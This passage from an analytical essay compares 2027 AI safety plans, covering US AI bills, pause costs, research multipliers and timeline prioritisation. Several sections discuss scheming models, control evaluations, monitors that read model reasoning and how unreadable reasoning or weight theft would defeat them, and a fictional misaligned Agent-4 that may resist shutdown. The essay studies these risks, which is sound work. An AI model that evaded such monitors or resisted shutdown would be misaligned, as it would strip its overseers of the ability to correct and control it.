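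Kaplan's objections are to the measure and do not rule out a shared limit. Amodei's argument against pausing alone would not apply to such a limit. But the two companies would still need a measure they both trusted, someone to check the results, and the agreement of Google, xAI and their Chinese competitors.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones.

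| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the AI Futures Project wants, because evaluators inside a company could see models before release. Approval at release alone would not be enough, since an intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside a company, as in *AI 2027*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Reason described the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

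### What could take effect in time

In November, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an AI better than the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody slowed development. The bills would probably not take effect by then. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it at the end of March 2027, they would start in late September 2028, about two months before the median date in Kokotajlo's August forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work, which was November 2028.

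Plan A's monitoring system could be ready sooner, but only if the two governments agreed almost immediately. If they reached a deal in January 2027, a crash programme would finish the system between July 2027 and July 2028. Governments could switch off chips in the meantime, at great economic cost.

Of these proposals, only a limit on research computing and an agreement between companies could plausibly slow AI during 2027 without China's consent. The limit needs a government willing to impose it, and the order against Claude suggests that a president can act faster than Congress. The agreement needs no law, but companies could abandon it as easily as Anthropic abandoned its own promise to pause. Funding monitoring devices would not slow AI in 2027, but it may be the most urgent spending, because without them a frightened government in 2028 would have to either trust its rival or turn the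 chips off.

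## How coherent the 2027 plans are

Plan A would need two governments and about ten years, whereas the plans for 2027 had to work with one company or one country and a delay of a few months at most. The table compares Aschenbrenner's programme, Hobbhahn's plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* and the slowdown ending that *AI 2027* describes but does not recommend.

| | "Situational Awareness" | Hobbhahn's plan | Slowdown ending of "AI 2027" |
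|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The US government, with the leading companies merged into one project | One AI company, with some government protection | A committee of executives and officials |
| What it keeps | Military-style security, monitoring, AI-assisted alignment research | SL4 security, readable reasoning, monitoring, research on scheming | Readable reasoning, outside researchers, security at SL4 or SL5 |
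| What it drops | Ordinary regulation; a safety treaty during the race | Major treaties and laws; any delay beyond three months | A negotiated pause with China; a deciding role for Congress |
| What it postpones until AI can help | Aligning superintelligence; a deal with China, until the United States is clearly winning | Most alignment research, including methods for superhuman AI | Aligning superintelligence; a treaty, which AI systems then write |
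| What must be true | Washington acts before the intelligence explosion, and the American lead is long enough to spend | Leaders are trustworthy, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research can't scheme successfully | Someone catches Agent-4, it lets people shut it down, and three months are enough to align a replacement |

Most of these measures would be worth having on their own. Together they form a plan only if somebody funds all of them, there is time to carry them out, and the plan can withstand events that could undo several measures at once.

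### Who would pay

As Hobbhahn conceded, a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might also refuse the extra cost of readable reasoning.

Hobbhahn imagines a company that won't wait longer than three months, yet he wants it to accept double the running cost in ordinary uses and five times the cost in high-stakes ones. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as on Aschenbrenner's trend, the doubling cancels roughly three and a half months of growth, and the fivefold increase cancels more than eight.

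The comparison is crude because a company can buy more chips but not more time. Customers may also bear part of the cost. Hobbhahn expected good monitoring to offset some of the cost, since developers would learn sooner whether their alignment methods worked. A company might therefore reject a six-month pause but still pay for readable reasoning, at least while the cost stayed near the lower end of his range.

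His wishes about pausing are harder to reconcile. The company could find the evidence that its leaders had agreed would make them stop and still have no fix after three months, because retraining or replacing a scheming model could easily take longer than that.

He also listed "sufficiently good international AI governance" among the conditions he hoped would hold, while assuming there would be no major treaty. Both are possible if good governance means export controls, audits and voluntary promises, but these would do little about developers who had made no promises.

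One reader asked what would happen if open-weight models were already dangerous by the time governments restricted training, since people could make them more capable with cheap further training. Another replied that if almost anyone could build superintelligence, governance would be nearly useless, so planners should mostly ignore that case. The first reader, who was about 80% confident that this was the real situation, answered, "I don't want to just give up in 80% of cases!" A minimum plan can reasonably leave out unlikely problems, but this reader thought Hobbhahn had left out the most likely one.

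A third reader thought a sudden rise in public and government alarm could make a treaty between the United States and China possible in a few weeks to a year. If so, the assumption that there will be no treaty could prove wrong, but only a company or government with a proposal ready would benefit.

Aschenbrenner wrote that no lab had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, which is one reason he turned to the government. But a president who took charge because a few months' lead could decide a war would be reluctant, for the same reason, to give up six months for safety.

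He himself described a dilemma in which officials consider delaying a training run by three months because the safety tests are unclear, then learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He did not say what they should do. He wasn't confident that a government project would handle such decisions well, and argued only that start-ups would handle them worse. That is a fair defence of the project as the better of two bad options, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to choose the delay.

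In the slowdown ending, a leak and a public scandal make the company willing to slow down. This is believable, since OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their training after the incidents of summer 2026. But a company that slows down only after a scandal has less time left to benefit from doing so.

### How much research fits into three months

A short delay could still be valuable if AI does research fast enough. Multiplying the length of a delay by the progress multiplier gives an estimate of how much research fits into it. At a multiplier of 100, a three-month delay allows 300 months of research, or 25 years.

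| Multiplier | Comparable system in "AI 2027" | Research done in three months | The same, if people must do a tenth of the work | Time needed for a century of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Between Agent-4 and Safer-3 | 25 years | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| 50 | Agent-4 in September 2027 | 12.5 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 20 | Safer-1 | 5 years | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 3 | Agent-2 | 9 months | 7.5 months | 33 years |

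Hobbhahn hoped for a century of safety research in less than a year, which would require research to go more than 100 times faster. Lifland and his colleagues calculated a speedup of about 1.7 times for Anthropic in November 2026. At that rate, three months would produce about five months of research.

These multipliers apply to research on making AI more capable, and alignment research may not speed up as much. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's ten or so alignment researchers can use a huge number of Agent-3 copies, which write experiments very quickly. But the team is still "bottlenecked on human judgment", because Agent-3 can't reliably tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

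The fourth column of the table shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project would take people 100 months, and they have to do ten months of that work themselves, reading results and deciding what to believe. An AI with a multiplier of 100 finishes the other 90 months of work in less than one. The project still takes almost 11 months, so it goes about nine times faster, not 100. Doubling the AI's multiplier from 50 to 100 lets a three-month delay fit in only about two more months of work, measured at human speed.

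The tenth is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real share. If people had to do 1% of the work, three months at a multiplier of 100 would give about 12.5 years of research. Better ways of checking AI's work could therefore add more research time than faster AI would. They could also do harm if a company wrongly believed that its people no longer needed to check something.

Alignment might instead speed up more than capabilities. A shortage of chips for experiments holds back capabilities research, while some alignment work needs a lot of thought and few chips. In an appendix, *AI 2027* gives this as a reason Agent-4 makes such fast progress in understanding what happens inside neural networks. The 2026 experiments don't settle which effect is stronger, because the agents worked on problems that a program could score.

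The size of the human team matters too. Five years of work is 50 person-years for a team of ten researchers and 1,500 for a team of 300. Bringing in outside experts may therefore help OpenBrain as much as a much better model would.

A company also has to choose when to use its delay. If it stops when it has a model like Agent-2, it gets only nine months' worth of research from a three-month delay, but the model is still fairly easy to check. If it waits for a model like Agent-4, it could get more than a decade's worth in the same three months, but from a system it has much less reason to trust. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain avoids this choice by going back to a model whose reasoning people can read and monitor, though it does research more slowly.

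Higher multipliers also mean that a developer gives up more progress by delaying. In September 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent, and at a multiplier of 50 it makes more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. Its leaders would give up that progress just when a delay could do the most for safety. If both sides agreed to stop, OpenBrain would lose much less by delaying, but each of the three plans drops or postpones such an agreement.

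In Hobbhahn's defence, his plan covers only the period up to the first aligned AI of about human level, and three months might be enough to repeat a stage of training or repair a monitor. The calculation is a stronger objection to the next step, in which the AI does a century of research while the company's rivals continue to race.

### Safeguards that fail together

All three plans rely on several imperfect safeguards, and a single event could disable several of them at once. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance of an event that disables all of them, that chance rises to about 5.1%. A fourth such safeguard, also vulnerable to that event, would reduce it only to 5.0%.

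One such event would be models' reasoning becoming unreadable. Monitors that read it would stop working, and researchers could no longer test whether it was faithful. The slowdown ending of "AI 2027" would also lose its main alignment method.

Hobbhahn's fallback is control, an approach Redwood Research developed that treats the model as a schemer and limits the harm it can do. When he wrote *What's the short timeline plan?*, researchers had tried control mainly on small tasks or on systems that did little on their own. He wanted perhaps 100 times as much control research, using the AI companies' best agents.

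Researchers also had to decide what counted as a fair test of control, in which one team designs the defences and another plays the scheming model. If the attackers know everything the defenders know and can train against their methods, they will almost certainly win. Hobbhahn thought rules based on how a company would really use the model might be fairer. If the harshest rules turned out to be realistic, his fallback would be much weaker, so he wanted companies to know as soon as possible.

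Aschenbrenner suggested that companies might treat readable and faithful reasoning as a red line, but he also expected that models would almost certainly have stopped reasoning in words by the end of the intelligence explosion. His plan would therefore lose this safeguard when the models were hardest to understand.

The theft of a model's weights would defeat several measures at once. Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs' precautions would then no longer matter, because everyone would depend on how careful China and North Korea were. The theft would also shorten the lead the company needed for any delay.

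Merging companies into one project makes the weights easier to guard, but a single successful attack could then expose everything. *AI 2027* mentions this problem in China, where centralisation quickly improves DeepCent's security but creates a single point of failure. Aschenbrenner's national project and the merged OpenBrain would have the same weakness.

All three texts also have AI help defend the computers it runs on. Aschenbrenner wanted automated researchers to strengthen security, and Hobbhahn wanted security staff to get new models early. In *AI 2027*, some copies of Agent-4 watch OpenBrain's network and look for weaknesses, which other copies then repair. If the AI is misaligned, the company can lose its defence against spies and its ability to contain the AI at the same time.

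Losing a lead would do as much damage. A company whose rivals had caught up would have no time for automated alignment research and would find it harder to justify slow, readable models. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the moment to offer China a deal might never come.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains its lead partly by taking over its American rivals' chips and partly through American cyberattacks, which slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February. A lead that depends on sabotage could vanish once the other side improves its defences, and the attacks could start a war.

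Hobbhahn wanted strong evidence that safeguards fail independently, or even that each tends to work where another fails. He suggested first checking whether monitors that see only a model's output miss the same cases as simple probes of its internal activity. This comparison would be useful because a probe might still work after the model's reasoning became unreadable. It wouldn't help against theft or the loss of a lead, which no monitor can prevent.

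Without evidence that the safeguards fail independently, a company can't multiply their failure rates together and present the result as its level of risk. The safeguards are still useful, since two monitors that often miss the same cases catch more together than either would alone.

### Planning for a date that may be wrong

An early date can deserve its own plan even if a later one is more likely. To decide how to divide effort between dates, Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) multiplies the probability of each date by the good that people could do if it turned out to be right.

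Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 and a 40% chance that this happens around 2035. Suppose also that a team could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by three percentage points in the early case but one point in the later case. Preparing for 2027 would then reduce the risk by 0.6 points on average, while preparing for 2035 would reduce it by 0.4 points, even though 2035 is twice as likely.

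The team might well achieve more in the early case, because fewer people would have prepared for it and the risk would probably be higher. A reader of the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* added that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. The reader gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and thought most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines.

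Forethought objected that this argument ignores how the value of a future without an AI takeover depends on when full automation comes. It estimated that such a future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if full automation came around 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because rapid early progress makes it more likely that a few people will seize extreme power. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would then be worth the same as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. In the example, the value of preparing for 2035 rises from 0.4 to between 0.52 and 0.6, so the advantage of preparing for 2027 shrinks or disappears. Forethought called its note rough, and such small differences are well within the uncertainty of the guesses behind them.

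One analysis concluded that whether a person should prepare for transformative AI arriving early or later depends on what they have to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for an early date. Funders may do more by preparing for a later one, because it takes years to train researchers and build organisations. The 2027 plans are fairly consistent with this advice, since they mostly describe work for people who already have the skills.

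Preparing for an early date can also make things worse if AI arrives later. Suppose the risk of takeover is 40% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 and 20% if that happens around 2035. A plan that speeds up the race might move ten percentage points of probability from the later date to the earlier one, which would add two percentage points of risk. That is more than three times the 0.6 points that the team's preparations removed, and moving three points of probability would be enough to cancel the benefit.

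The numbers are again only an example, but they show why Aschenbrenner's plan is harder to defend than Hobbhahn's. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that calling for an American victory speeds up the race. If that is right, his plan makes the early date more likely. But if China would race anyway, the plan barely changes the probability, and this objection is much weaker.

The reader who favoured short timelines thought that work aimed at an early date usually does little harm if AI comes later, while work aimed at a later date is less useful if AI comes early. This is plausible for monitors, security and research on scheming, but much less so for a government takeover or a decision to put off diplomacy. Another reader drew the opposite lesson from short timelines, arguing that if there is too little time to solve alignment, people should put more effort into gaining time, for example by seeking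 a pause.

Some work that prepares for transformative AI arriving after 2027 has to start before anyone knows when it will arrive. Forethought's examples are building a community of AI safety researchers in China, teaching students, and supporting junior politicians who might later hold senior office. A funder who cut these efforts in 2025 because of the 2027 forecasts could not restore them in 2030 just by funding them again.

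Long research projects may suffer less from short timelines. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished research to AI systems once the systems can continue it. Even a very incomplete research programme would give the AI a direction chosen by people, who would then rely less on the AI's own judgement. This is a good reason to keep funding basic alignment research, which Hobbhahn gave a lower priority because it was unlikely to succeed by 2027. The argument doesn't apply as well to building relationships between officials or public trust, because an AI can't finish that work for them.

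The field can plan for more than one arrival date. In *broad timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin the date down, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how people divide the work than for what any one person does. A commenter on the essay pointed out that one of Kokotajlo's forecasts gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term, 35% in the next term and 37% after that. A field that shared those odds would need plans for arrival during this term and for the 72% chance that it comes later.

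Hobbhahn's minimum plan for bad conditions holds up well against the objection that AGI may arrive later than 2027, because a company that has built good monitors by then can still use them if AGI arrives in 2035. Aschenbrenner's programme goes further. If the United States merged its AI companies and entered an open race with China, and 2027 then passed without AGI, those choices would be much harder to reverse than a company's decision to build monitors.
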